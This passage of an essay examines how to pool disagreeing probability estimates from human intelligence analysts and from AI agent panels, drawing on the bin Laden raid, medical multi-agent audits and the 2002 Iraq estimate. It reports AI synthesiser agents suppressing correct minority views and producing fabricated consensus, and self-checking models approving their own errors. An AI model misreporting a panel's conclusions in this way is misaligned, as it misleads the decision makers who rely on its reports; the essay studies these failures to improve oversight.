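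| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| Pooled by log-odds: 75% | 2.95 to 1 | 1.08 |

This rule gives 75 percent, because moving from 80 to 95 percent is a much bigger step in odds than in percentage points. In the supplier example, both rules give 50 percent because the estimates are symmetrical around 50.

The plain average suits the urn example, in which one of the estimates is right and nobody can tell which. It also gives probabilities that add up to 100 percent when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose one analyst gives bin Laden, another terrorist and a drug dealer probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and a second analyst gives them 40, 30 and 30. The plain averages are 60, 20 and 20. Averaging the log-odds of each answer separately gives about 62, 18 and 18, which add up to only 98, so the synthesiser would have to adjust them.

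The case for averaging log-odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose two analysts are at 40 and 80 percent, and both then learn of a clue that is three times as likely if bin Laden is in the compound as if he isn't. The clue triples each analyst's odds. A synthesiser that averages log-odds gets 83 percent whether it pools the estimates before or after the analysts update on the clue. With plain averages, it gets 82 percent if it pools first and 79 percent if it pools afterwards.

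Log-odds averaging also gives extreme estimates more influence. If the CIA team leader had answered 99 percent instead of 95, the plain average would have risen by one point, to 70, but the log-odds pool would have risen from 75 to 82. If he had answered 100 percent, the pool would have been 100 regardless of the other estimates. This extra influence is appropriate if an analyst who is nearly certain has decisive evidence, but it is risky with AI analysts, since Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on hard questions. A designer who wants to use log-odds should at least limit the estimates to a range such as 5 to 95 percent, or correct them using the model's past results.

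Analysts who know their estimates will be pooled may also exaggerate to pull the result their way. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that analysts already have this motive whenever they disagree in front of a decision maker, and that colleagues who notice exaggeration can give it less weight. With AI analysts, the designer can leave the pooling out of their instructions.

#### Extremising

Some forecasters also *extremise* the pooled estimate, which means moving it away from 50 percent. They usually do this by multiplying the log-odds by a number greater than 1. Multiplying by 2 would turn the 75 percent in the Abbottabad example into 90 percent.

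Analysts who each hold only part of the evidence will each be less certain than someone who held all of it, so their average is too cautious, and extremising corrects for that. But if everyone has read the same file, there is no missing evidence to make up for. Morell thought this was the case in 2011. He told Bowden that the disagreement did not come from people having different intelligence, since "We are all looking at the same things." Extremising their average would have counted the same clues repeatedly.

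Moving the combined estimate further from 50 percent is risky for AI panels because the models may share their errors. If they do, five answers of 75 percent may provide little more evidence than one. A designer can choose the multiplier for this adjustment by testing the panel on questions with known answers. For an overconfident panel, the best multiplier may be below 1, which moves the estimate back towards 50 percent.

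### When the analysts have different evidence

Averaging can fail badly when analysts know different things. In a footnote, Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start by thinking there is a 5 percent chance that one country will attack its neighbour by the end of the year. Analyst A then learns that the country is secretly importing huge quantities of arms and raises her estimate to 30 percent. Analyst B learns that its air force is holding large, unannounced exercises and raises his to 40 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against concluding that the chance is between 30 and 40 percent, because each analyst would presumably have given a higher estimate after seeing the other's evidence.

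If the clues are independent, apart from their connection to a coming war, it is possible to calculate how much higher. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. Going from there to 30 percent multiplies the odds by about 8.1, and going to 40 percent multiplies them by about 12.7. Someone who knew both facts should multiply by both:

1/19 × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4

Odds of 5.4 to 1 are a probability of about 84 percent.

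| Method | Likelihood of war |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 35% |
| Average of log-odds | 35% |
| Average of log-odds, multiplied by 2 | 22% |
| Combining the two clues | 84% |

Extremising makes the answer worse here. Both analysts started at 5 percent, and the evidence should move the estimate up from there, but extremising moves estimates away from 50 percent and so lowers 35 percent to 22. A synthesiser given only "30 percent" and "40 percent" can't detect this error; it would also need each analyst's starting point and reasons.

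The 84 percent depends on the clues being independent. If the arms and the exercises were both part of one programme to modernise the air force, the second clue would add little to the first. The right answer could then be only a little above 40 percent, and someone who knows the subject would have to judge how much the clues overlap.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's answer is to give all the analysts the same evidence before they make their estimates. This can be hard in an intelligence agency, where secrecy limits who may read what, but a company can usually send the same file to all its AI analysts and run them again for a small fee. If they still disagree, averaging their estimates is easier to defend.

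### What is it worth to find out who is right?

The urn argument is about a choice made now. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that it doesn't settle whether to choose now or investigate first.

Suppose an engineer in the supplier example could establish which pair of analysts has read the update logs correctly. She would learn whether the likelihood of a compromise is about 15 percent (the average of 12 and 18) or about 85 percent, but not whether the supplier was actually compromised. If it is 15, the company should stay connected, at an expected cost of 0.6 units. If it is 85, it should disconnect, at a cost of 1. Both results are equally likely beforehand, so the expected cost with the check is 0.8. Without the check, the likelihood is still 50 percent and the company would disconnect at a cost of 1, so the check is worth up to 0.2 units.

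| The estimate is either | Mean | Expected cost after a check | Most that the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40% or 60% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 15% or 85% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0% or 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A company that got only the mean couldn't tell these four cases apart. The second row shows that disagreement alone doesn't make a check worthwhile. The company should disconnect at both 40 and 60 percent, so paying to settle the disagreement wouldn't change its decision. A check has value only if it could move the estimate across the 25 percent threshold.

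Friedman and Zeckhauser would deal with this by reporting a single likelihood and how responsive it is to new information. They give three examples of what analysts might have told Obama in April 2011, each with a likelihood of 70 percent but a different outlook for the next month. The last column applies the same figures to the supplier, at the costs used above.

| Outlook for the estimate over the next month | Value of waiting in the supplier example |
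|---|---|
| No new information: equally likely to end at 60, 70 or 80% | 0 |
| Small shifts: 75% chance of rising to 80%, 20% of falling to 50%, 5% of falling to 0% | 0.05 |
| Possible answer: 35% chance of rising to 100%, 15% of falling to 0%, 50% of staying at 70% | 0.15 |

In every row, the possible later estimates average 70 percent. They must, because an analyst that expects its estimate to rise should raise it today. A synthesiser can use this rule to catch inconsistent answers. If an analyst answers 70 percent but adds that tomorrow's records will probably raise the estimate to 90 and can't lower it, at least one of those statements is wrong.

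The pair of figures works well in the supplier case. A synthesiser could report "50 percent now, and a check of the logs will move this to about 15 or 85", which would give the company what it needs to decide whether to pay for the check. But the synthesiser can write this only if it has noticed that the analysts disagree about the logs, which pooling their four percentages wouldn't reveal.

By April 2011, Obama had little to gain by waiting, and waiting was also risky. McRaven told CTC Sentinel that he wanted a dark night and that the modified helicopters performed poorly in heat. If the raid didn't happen in the first half of May, he expected to have to wait about four months for cooler weather, and the secret might have leaked by then.

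### When the reasons and the conclusion disagree

A single number or vote also depends on which question the synthesiser pools answers to. Suppose the intruder got in through the supplier's software only if the intruder's file arrived with the supplier's update and that file opened the network. Three analysts each judge both points.

| | File came with the update | File opened the network | Supplier was the way in |
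|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Analyst 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each analyst's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not, because two out of three accept each premise and two out of three reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars noticed it in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a contract, and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct would have broken it, yet most of the judges rule for the defendant.

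A report on this panel could mislead without saying anything false. Almost any reader would blame the supplier if the report said "Most analysts think the file came with the update, and most think it opened the network," but would clear the supplier if it said "Most analysts do not think the supplier was the way in."

The same problem can arise when analysts give percentages. Suppose two analysts treat the two points as independent. One gives them probabilities of 90 and 20 percent, and the other gives 20 and 90. Each multiplies the two figures and gets 18 percent, which is below the 25 percent line, so both would have the company stay connected. A synthesiser that averaged the analysts' figures would get 55 percent for each point, and multiplying those averages would give 30 percent. It would then recommend disconnecting, although both analysts would advise against it.

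If one of the two analysts is right about everything, as in the story of the urns, the correct answer is 18 percent. But each may be right about the point on which he is more confident, because he found something the other missed. In that case the likelihood is 90 percent of 90 percent, or 81 percent. If each is right about the point he doubts, it is 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. The pooled figure of 18 percent is a poor guide to these possibilities, even though the analysts agree on it exactly. The company would do better to ask each analyst what he found.

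Friedman and Zeckhauser don't discuss the dilemma. They limit their argument to yes-or-no questions and suggest breaking a broader one, such as where bin Laden is living, into a separate question for each place. Plain averages work here because he can be in only one place at a time and the averaged likelihoods still add up correctly. Averaging becomes a problem when a conclusion depends on several premises together, as most conclusions in a long AI-written analysis do.

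### Who chooses the weights?

Someone has to choose how much weight each estimate gets, even if the choice is to weight them equally. Friedman and Zeckhauser want the analysts to do this before the decision maker sees anything. The analysts could rate their own credibility or debate whose estimate is soundest, or the team could appoint a "synthesizer" to assess how plausible the different estimates are instead of analysing the intelligence. Otherwise the decision maker has to choose the weights, though he has no training in it, knows less about the evidence and may hardly know the people advising him.

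That is a fair description of Obama's position, but the Abbottabad case also shows how open to dispute the weights are. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have discounted the lowest estimate because it came from a red team, a group told to attack the main analysis. Morell remembers two red teams at the CIA, and one of them doesn't fit that description. The head of the counterterrorism centre had asked four trusted analysts from outside the centre to read all the intelligence and tell him what they thought. They thought bin Laden was there, but were less confident than the team already working on the case. This sounds more like an independent second opinion, which would deserve full weight. It isn't clear which group produced the lowest figures.

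The team leader's judgment is just as hard to weigh. He knew the evidence best, but some colleagues suspected he was seeing what he hoped to see.

| Weights on 40, 60, 80 and 95% | Plain average |
|---|---|
| Equal | 69% |
| Leave out the 40 | 78% |
| Count the 40 twice | 63% |
| Leave out the 95 | 60% |

None of these choices is absurd, yet the answer varies by 18 percentage points depending on which one is used. The difference probably wouldn't have changed Obama's decision, since he was willing to go ahead at 50 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser rightly add that a good outcome doesn't prove the process was sound. Still, Obama's approach has some merit, because if an action is worth taking at 50 percent, nobody needs to settle whether the figure is 60 or 78.

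The company in the supplier example can use the same idea. With the low pair at about 15 percent and the high pair at about 85, the pooled likelihood falls below 25 percent only if the high pair gets less than one-seventh of the weight. A decision maker who knows this only has to decide whether she distrusts the high pair that much, without accepting anyone's exact weights.

When the choice of weights changes the decision, whoever sets them has in effect made it. Friedman and Zeckhauser insist that analysts should inform a decision and not interfere with it. On an AI panel, the weights may come from a line of code or from a model's unexplained preference for one answer, and Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another tends to accept errors they both make. Someone at the company has to be accountable for the result, because a formula or a model can't be. She can be accountable only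 if she knows what the weights were and could have changed them.

Obama did learn something from the spread of estimates that an average would have hidden. In Morell's account, which Friedman and Zeckhauser relate in their later paper on confidence, the president asked why Morell put the probability at 60 percent when the head of the bin Laden team put it at 95. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers had had a run of successes and trusted their methods. He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and was wary of resting a major decision on circumstantial evidence. Bowden told NPR that Morell even thought the evidence about Iraq had been stronger. Morell recalls that this exchange did much to frame the president's choice.

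In 2014 Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted the president to get one likelihood and one statement of responsiveness, "but only one of each". The later paper is more favourable to the range, and uses Morell's story to illustrate how disagreement can prompt a decision maker to look into its causes. The two positions are compatible if the single number is for choosing an action and the range is for asking questions. Morell told Obama that the 35-point gap came from experience and temperament, so more intelligence of the same kind was unlikely to close it. If the gap had come from two interpretations of one intercepted phone call, the average would still have been 69 percent, but the president could have had someone listen to the call again.

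## Where does disagreement get lost before a person sees it?

President Obama could ask Morell about his 60 percent because Morell had given him the figure in person. An AI analyst's answer often goes through several steps before anyone reads it, and it can change or disappear at each one. Suppose the system in the supplier example has its four analysts discuss the case before a synthesiser writes the report.

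| Step | How the company could lose the 12 percent estimate |
|---|---|
| First answers | The analysts are copies of one model and share an error, so none of them arrives at a low figure |
| Discussion | The analyst sees two confident high figures and raises its own to 75 percent |
| Synthesis | The synthesiser sides with the larger group, or with an analyst whose prompt calls it the forensics expert |
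| Final report | The report gives a conclusion without the vote, and the system doesn't keep the first answers |

### An audit of six medical systems

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) followed answers through all of these steps. They applied their audit method, MedAgentAudit, to six systems in which AI agents imitate a team of doctors. Typically, the agents analyse a question separately and comment on one another's views, and then a synthesiser or "decision-maker" agent settles the answer. The researchers ran each system on 100 questions from each of six medical test sets, with four models on the three text sets and four on the three image sets, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a case ran on the same model.

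GPT-5.2 first described the failures in 720 logs, and two clinical experts sorted its descriptions into ten types. Two experts then independently labelled another 360 logs and found no failure outside the ten types. Finally, Gemini-3-Flash checked fixed steps in all 14,400 cases for these failures, without intervening. Four of the ten types directly concern dissent.

| Failure | Share of audited cases | Flags that experts confirmed |
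|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views during discussion | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| The synthesiser defers to an agent's assigned role | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| The synthesiser neglects contradictions in the agents' reasoning | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| The synthesiser suppresses a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

The last column comes from a check of the auditor. For each of the ten failures, the researchers sampled 20 steps the auditor had flagged and 20 it had not. Three medical experts judged each step by majority vote, without seeing the auditor's verdict. They confirmed 152 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps.

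The auditor flags too much. If 14 in 20 is typical, the true rate of suppression is closer to 3.6 percent than 5.11, and deference to roles is closer to 19 percent than 29. But the rates could also be too low. The experts found no missed suppression in 20 unflagged steps, but a sample of 20 can't rule out a miss rate of several percent, which would matter because the auditor left about 95 percent of cases unflagged. The experts also agreed with one another least about the three synthesis failures. The auditor, Gemini-3-Flash, was also one of the models under audit, and it had the lowest suppression rates on both text and images. It may have done better, or it may have overlooked mistakes that it would make itself, like the graders that Kim and colleagues tested.

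#### A right answer that disappeared

In one case, the agents had to decide whether an image showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, which is in the base of the skull. In the first round, an agent running on the model Qwen-3VL correctly said that it did. But in its explanation, the agent mistook a white specimen label for a surgical clamp, and so treated a post-mortem image as a picture of an operation. The agents built on this mistake in their discussion and unanimously agreed on the wrong answer.

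The dissent here disappeared before the final answer, without a synthesiser overruling anyone. A doctor who saw only the last round would have seen complete agreement. The first round would have shown her the right answer, but she would have had to look at the image herself to know it was right.

#### Why repetition is so much commoner than suppression

Repetition was about 19 times as common as suppression, so most of it can't have caused a correct minority view to be lost. Agents that are right from the start also repeat themselves, harmlessly. The 98 percent figure mainly shows that a second round of agreement is poor evidence, because the agents are mostly restating their conclusions without re-examining the case.

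Suppression requires a wrong majority and a correct minority. Most cases probably had no correct minority to suppress, so a dissenter's chance of being overruled could be much higher than 5.11 percent. At synthesis and decision steps in the second and third rounds, the rate was 17 to 19 percent, though only 983 of the 15,601 checks for suppression came from those rounds. The higher rate doesn't show that extra rounds are harmful, since systems mostly go on to another round when the agents still disagree.

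Suppression doesn't explain most of the errors. In the four systems that the auditor covered fully, it flagged 481 cases, and the systems gave 2,585 wrong answers. Even if every flagged case ended in a wrong answer, more than four-fifths of the errors had another cause. Probably, in many of them, no agent had the right answer at the end of the discussion, and often none had it at the start. Preserving dissent would not help with errors that all the agents share.

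Teamwork also did little to improve accuracy. According to the published totals, single models answered 73.7 percent of the questions correctly, and the six systems scored between 70.2 and 74.3 percent.

Deferring to an agent's role is harder to defend than deferring to repetition, because the agent called a radiologist ran on the same model as the other agents. In one case, the synthesiser followed the radiology agent's reading of a pelvic scan over that of two other specialist agents. In another, the radiology agent correctly saw that the ventricles of the brain were enlarged, but the synthesiser sided with two agents that thought they were normal. Always trusting the radiology agent would have corrected the second answer, but the agent's title is no reason to expect that rule to work in general.

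A unanimous answer can also hide a disagreement. In a third case, three specialists chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The synthesiser described this as a difference in terminology. At most one of the rules can be right, and a doctor would need to know which when treating the next patient.

### Do agents give way to one another?

Conformity in language models is typically compared with the results of psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people answered simple questions after a group of his confederates had all given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that participants went along with the group on about 32 percent of these trials. The rate of conformity varies far more among language models.

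In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested four open models on factual questions that each had already answered correctly. Three scripted peers then asserted the same wrong answer without giving reasons. Qwen3.5-4B abandoned its correct answer 8 percent of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25 percent, Qwen3.6-27B 39 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 90 percent. The larger Qwen model switched much more often than the smaller one, so a designer can't assume that a bigger model will keep its correct answer. Adding peers didn't always increase the effect, since Gemma switched only 8 percent of the time when it faced five.

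Ni and Zou also looked for signs that the models still had the knowledge behind their first answers. One of their examples asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To get to Madrid, a model has to think of Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. If the peers all say Rome and the model agrees, Spain may still be present in its internal activity. The researchers measured how often the unstated link ranked among the 100 likeliest words in that activity, compared with an unrelated control. In agents that had adopted their peers' answer, the link ranked there more often than the control by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B and 22 to 24 points in Gemma and the larger Qwen, but only 3 points in Llama.

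This shows that an agent can state the majority's answer while the premise for its own answer is still active, so a synthesiser shouldn't count every changed vote as persuasion. It doesn't prove that the agents still privately believed their first answer, because they may just have worked out "Spain" again from the question.

Experiments with scripted peers who are always wrong can show only the harm of giving in to peers, but in a real discussion the peers may be right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer 4,900 questions and studied those on which the copies disagreed. They added a control that most such experiments lack, asking each agent to reconsider without seeing any other answer. The agents changed their answers in 37 percent of these cases. Without that control, many of these changes would have looked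 like the result of peer pressure.

Of the answers that agents kept after reconsidering, they changed 29 percent to a peer's answer once they saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. After adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's view, Hao and colleagues found that agents gave up a right answer about 24 percent of the time and accepted a right one from a peer about 33 percent of the time. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, these figures rose to 32 and 40 percent.

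But a lone correct analyst has little influence. In a further test, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent answered correctly 5.6 percent of the time when no peers were right, 14 percent when one was, 61 percent when two were and 89 percent when three were. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) also found that larger majorities produced more conformity. In human experiments, a single dissenter makes it much easier for others to resist the group, but the paper suggests that this may not hold for language models.

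### Does discussion beat a simple vote?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate among five copies of a small model with a majority vote taken before any debate, and the vote was more accurate on average. This matters because engineers usually add discussion to improve the answer, and a better answer might be worth losing some dissent. Over seven tests, the vote averaged 76.9 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, against 73.8 for the best form of debate and 72.1 for one agent alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4, 69.9 and 62.0. Debate did slightly better than the vote on a few tests, including one on professional medicine, but much worse on arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 percent of the time with Qwen and three rounds of open debate reduced accuracy to 67 percent.

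They also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent keeps a tally of points for each possible answer. Suppose it has 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60 percent. It then reads five answers from agents like itself and adds a point for each. On average three of the five are right, which makes the tally 9 to 6, still 60 percent. A single discussion may raise or lower the agent's belief, but on average it doesn't change. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

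The proof assumes that an agent counts every answer equally, no matter how good the reasons for it are. If right answers come with better reasons, and agents notice, discussion can help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing analysis in which Hu and others prove that debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions.

Hao and colleagues found that discussion improved individual agents' accuracy but not the group's. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2 percent after private reconsideration and 45.9 percent after full discussion. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote scored 77.35 percent in both cases. Compared with private reconsideration, discussion corrected 107 of the group's answers, changed another 107 from right to wrong, and required the models to process 57 percent more text.

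The best evidence on discussion comes from teams of different models. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models of varying strength talk for four rounds and then vote.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 76% | 78% |
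| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% |

Discussion did better than a plain vote on all five tests. Each test had only 100 questions, so chance could explain the smaller differences, but it is very unlikely to explain the doubling on Humanity's Last Exam. A likely reason for the advantage is that a plain vote counts weak and strong models equally, while discussion lets the strong ones persuade some of the others. Copies of one model don't differ in strength, so discussion lacks this advantage among them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues report that voting also held up well against debate in mixed groups. The best single model still did at least slightly better than the team on every test.

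Pappu and colleagues think the teams fell short because their members compromised. In one exercise, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent had the experts' reasoning. It argued against ranking a portable heater higher, partly because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent called these valid points and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse in this exercise, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. Compromise has one advantage, since a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage. But someone who reads only the agreed ranking can't tell whether compromise diluted an expert's view or a saboteur's.

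For a decision maker, the choice between a vote and a discussion matters less than whether the system records the analysts' answers before they discuss. If it does, she can get whatever benefit discussion brings and still see their independent answers.

### Do summaries keep minority positions?

Dissent that remains after the discussion can still be lost in the synthesis, because the synthesiser's instructions may not require it to report disagreement. A published prompt from the *MAVEN* system (2026) instructs the synthesiser to write a single "consensus draft", identify contradictions between its sources, and "state them objectively, or choose the side with stronger evidence". The synthesiser can follow this instruction by picking one side and never mentioning the other.

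AI summaries of people's opinions also represent minority views less well. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each question and asked participants whether they thought they held a minority view. On both questions examined in detail, every model's summary represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. Some of this is reasonable, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave things out, but a summary of four or five analysts' views doesn't have to omit any of them.

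*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, found that summaries attributed claims and kept disagreements better when the prompt told the model to preserve conflicts. It also warns of false balance when one side is demonstrably wrong. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes combining the sources' positions before a model writes any prose, so that the prose is less likely to smooth over their differences.

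Most of a synthesis can be unsupported by the debate it summarizes. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, simulated a crisis committee that had to divide a fixed budget, and gave its members conflicting data to force a deadlock. A second model then checked each sentence of the synthesis against the record of the debate. It found support for only 29 percent of sentences when the conflict was severe, and for 18 percent when it was mild.

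These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The synthesiser was told to find a consensus and had no option to report that there wasn't one. The score was also lower when there was less conflict to hide, which is odd. The test may be counting ordinary recommendations as unsupported because nobody had made them in the debate. Still, designers who require an agreed answer should expect the synthesiser to produce one even when the analysts disagree.

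### Remedies inside the system

The simplest precaution, which Reid and colleagues recommend, is to collect every analyst's answer before any of them sees another's. This takes almost no extra effort, and a vote on those answers is often as good as anything the discussion produces. But it does not make analysts independent if they weren't already. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that simulated policy panels reached an artificial consensus less often when each viewpoint had its own model than when one model played them all. Three designs based on the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's, gave negative results. The models were small, so larger ones might do better.

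The system should then keep those first answers in the record and visible to the analysts. When Ni and Zou replaced an agent's earlier answer with a note that it had submitted one, Qwen3.5-4B gave way to its peers 89 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. Designers often shorten long conversations to save money, and this result suggests that they should avoid cutting an agent's own first answer. The effect was this large in one small model, so designers should test for it in the models they use.

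Logging every change of answer, with its reason, would help a reader tell whether an analyst corrected a mistake or just gave in to the other analysts. The company can verify a reason like "I moved from 12 to 75 percent because the file's timestamp matches the update," but not "I moved because the other analyses were persuasive." But a model's stated reason may not be what caused the change. Zhu and colleagues flagged systems for contradicting themselves between rounds without new information in 18.5 percent of the cases where they could compare rounds, and GPT-4o often changed its answer even with no peers. A designer can run the control that Hao and colleagues used and ask each analyst to reconsider alone. If the answer still changes, it was unstable to begin with.

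Telling agents to resist their peers is less promising. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that reduced changes towards peers' answers but didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It blocked good changes along with bad ones and produced no detectable gain in accuracy. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a more selective system, which arranges the analysts' reasoning as a tree, finds the branches where it diverges and compares the evidence there, so a minority can win if its evidence is better. In the supplier example, the system might find that the disagreement depends entirely on when the intruder's file arrived. That would be worth telling the company even if the system then chose the wrong branch.

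The last safeguard is to check the synthesis against the original answers, as Masłowski and Chudziak do in their crisis committee. Their check sends unsupported sentences back to the synthesiser for correction. If fewer than 95 percent of sentences have support after three attempts, it issues a "divergence report" listing the unresolved claims and the sources in conflict. Correction raised the average share of supported sentences to about 60 percent, but 75 percent of the severe conflicts and 60 percent of the mild ones still ended in a divergence report. In a small study of 33 people, when the committee was deadlocked, participants rated their trust in the divergence report at an average of 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for an invented compromise.

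The choice of checker made a large difference. When the same model wrote and checked the synthesis, it approved 85.6 percent of the unsafe compromises. A stronger model from the same company rejected 63.3 percent of the outputs that no wording could reconcile. The researchers warn of circularity because a model also produced the scores, and they want a comparison with human judgements.

This kind of check catches what the synthesiser adds, but not what it leaves out. In the supplier example, a report that said only "Two analysts put the likelihood of compromise above 80 percent" would pass with a perfect score, because the record fully supports that sentence. So the system also needs to look for each original answer in the report. Percentages don't require a model, since a few lines of ordinary code can print all four first estimates without relying on the synthesiser to include them.

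## Does recording dissent, or assigning someone to dissent, improve decisions?

A few lines of code can show the company in the supplier example every analyst's first estimate, but the company still has to read the estimates and decide how much weight to give each one. American intelligence agencies have had a formal way of recording their disagreements since the 1950s. This has preserved some correct minority views, but it hasn't always changed what leaders did.

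### How an estimate prints a dissent

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgement on a question. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the agencies produce one. An officer of the National Intelligence Council manages the draft, specialists from each agency comment on it, and the agencies' representatives then meet to settle the text. A representative who disagrees with a passage can try to persuade the others and, if that fails, write a dissenting footnote.

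A note written by the dissenting agency has two advantages over a synthesiser's summary of a minority view. The agency states its view in its own words, so its opponents don't paraphrase it. The note also carries the agency's name, so a reader can consider what that agency is likely to know.

Estimates typically take three to six months. The one on Iraq's weapons took less than three weeks, and the council printed it on 1 October 2002. Analysts went over the draft in a single all-day meeting, and the council skipped its usual review by outside experts. Its vice chairman later told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". That claim was questionable on one important subject, because the International Atomic Energy Agency shared some of the dissenters' doubts.

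### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre rockets.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with the Energy Department. Its objection appears in full in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the estimate's declassified summary. INR pointed to the very large number of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them and how little Iraq had done to keep the purchases secret. It went further than the Energy Department, arguing that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

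| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Had Iraq restarted its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Imagery and Mapping Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes |
| INR | Probably not | Not shown |

The estimate attributed the CIA's view of the tubes to "most agencies", and four of the six agencies did hold it. The Senate Intelligence Committee points out that two of those four, the National Security Agency and the imagery agency, collect intelligence but don't analyse evidence from all sources. The other four agencies, which do, were split two to two.

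Even a count of two to two overstates how many separate judgements there were, because much of the dispute rested on two technical opinions. INR wrote that it accepted the technical opinion of the Energy Department, whose nuclear specialists thought the tubes would make bad centrifuges. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, says CIA analysts took confidence from an Army centre specialising in conventional weapons, which thought the tubes were poor choices for rocket bodies.

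If the estimate had presented the dispute that way, a reader might have asked what tubes Iraq used for the rockets it already had. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996, and those tubes had the same dimensions and material as the ones in dispute. This question was nearly a crux, and the evidence to answer it was already available.

The table's last column also doesn't show that one agency agreed for different reasons. The Energy Department rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme but accepted the conclusion. It relied on other signs, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, to which the other agencies gave little weight. Several months later, the agencies recalled their reporting on uranium from Niger because it was based on forged documents. The summary recorded that the Energy Department agreed about the programme and disagreed about the tubes, but it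 didn't give the department's reasons, so readers could not tell that one of the five agencies in the majority had relied on different and partly unsound evidence.

#### Where the objections appeared

Even someone who read only the summary would have found the objection to the claim about the tubes. The summary's first paragraph referred readers to INR's alternative view, which took up two paragraphs at the end, and the Energy Department's dissent appeared in brackets right after the claim it disputed.

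INR's other objection, that the claims about African uranium were "highly dubious", was much harder to find. The claims were on page 24, but the objection appeared on page 84, in the last sentence of a passage about aluminium tubes. A synthesiser that collects every dissent in an appendix could similarly separate an objection from the claim it disputes.

The objections became vaguer when the agencies wrote for the public. On 4 October 2002, three days after the council printed the estimate, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified paper with nearly the same summary. It reported that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. It did not name the Energy Department or INR, so readers could not tell that the second group included the government's own nuclear experts. The Air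 Force, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, had objected to the claim that Iraq's were probably for spreading biological weapons. The public paper omitted this objection and gave the claim as the belief of "most analysts". The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the paper usually used this wording where agencies disagreed.

The officials responsible gave fairly ordinary reasons for these changes. They said they left disagreements between agencies out of unclassified papers because Iraq might learn which cover story sounded plausible. They also removed phrases such as "we judge" because the paper might not name an author, and they weren't sure who "we" would be. Removing "We judge that" turned a judgement that "all key aspects" of Iraq's biological weapons programme "are active" into an unqualified statement. Telling a synthesiser to avoid the first person could accidentally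 cause the same error.

Director Tenet defended the estimate in a CIA (2003) statement: "We encourage dissent and reflect it in alternative views." That was a fair description of the classified version but not of the public one.

#### Who read them

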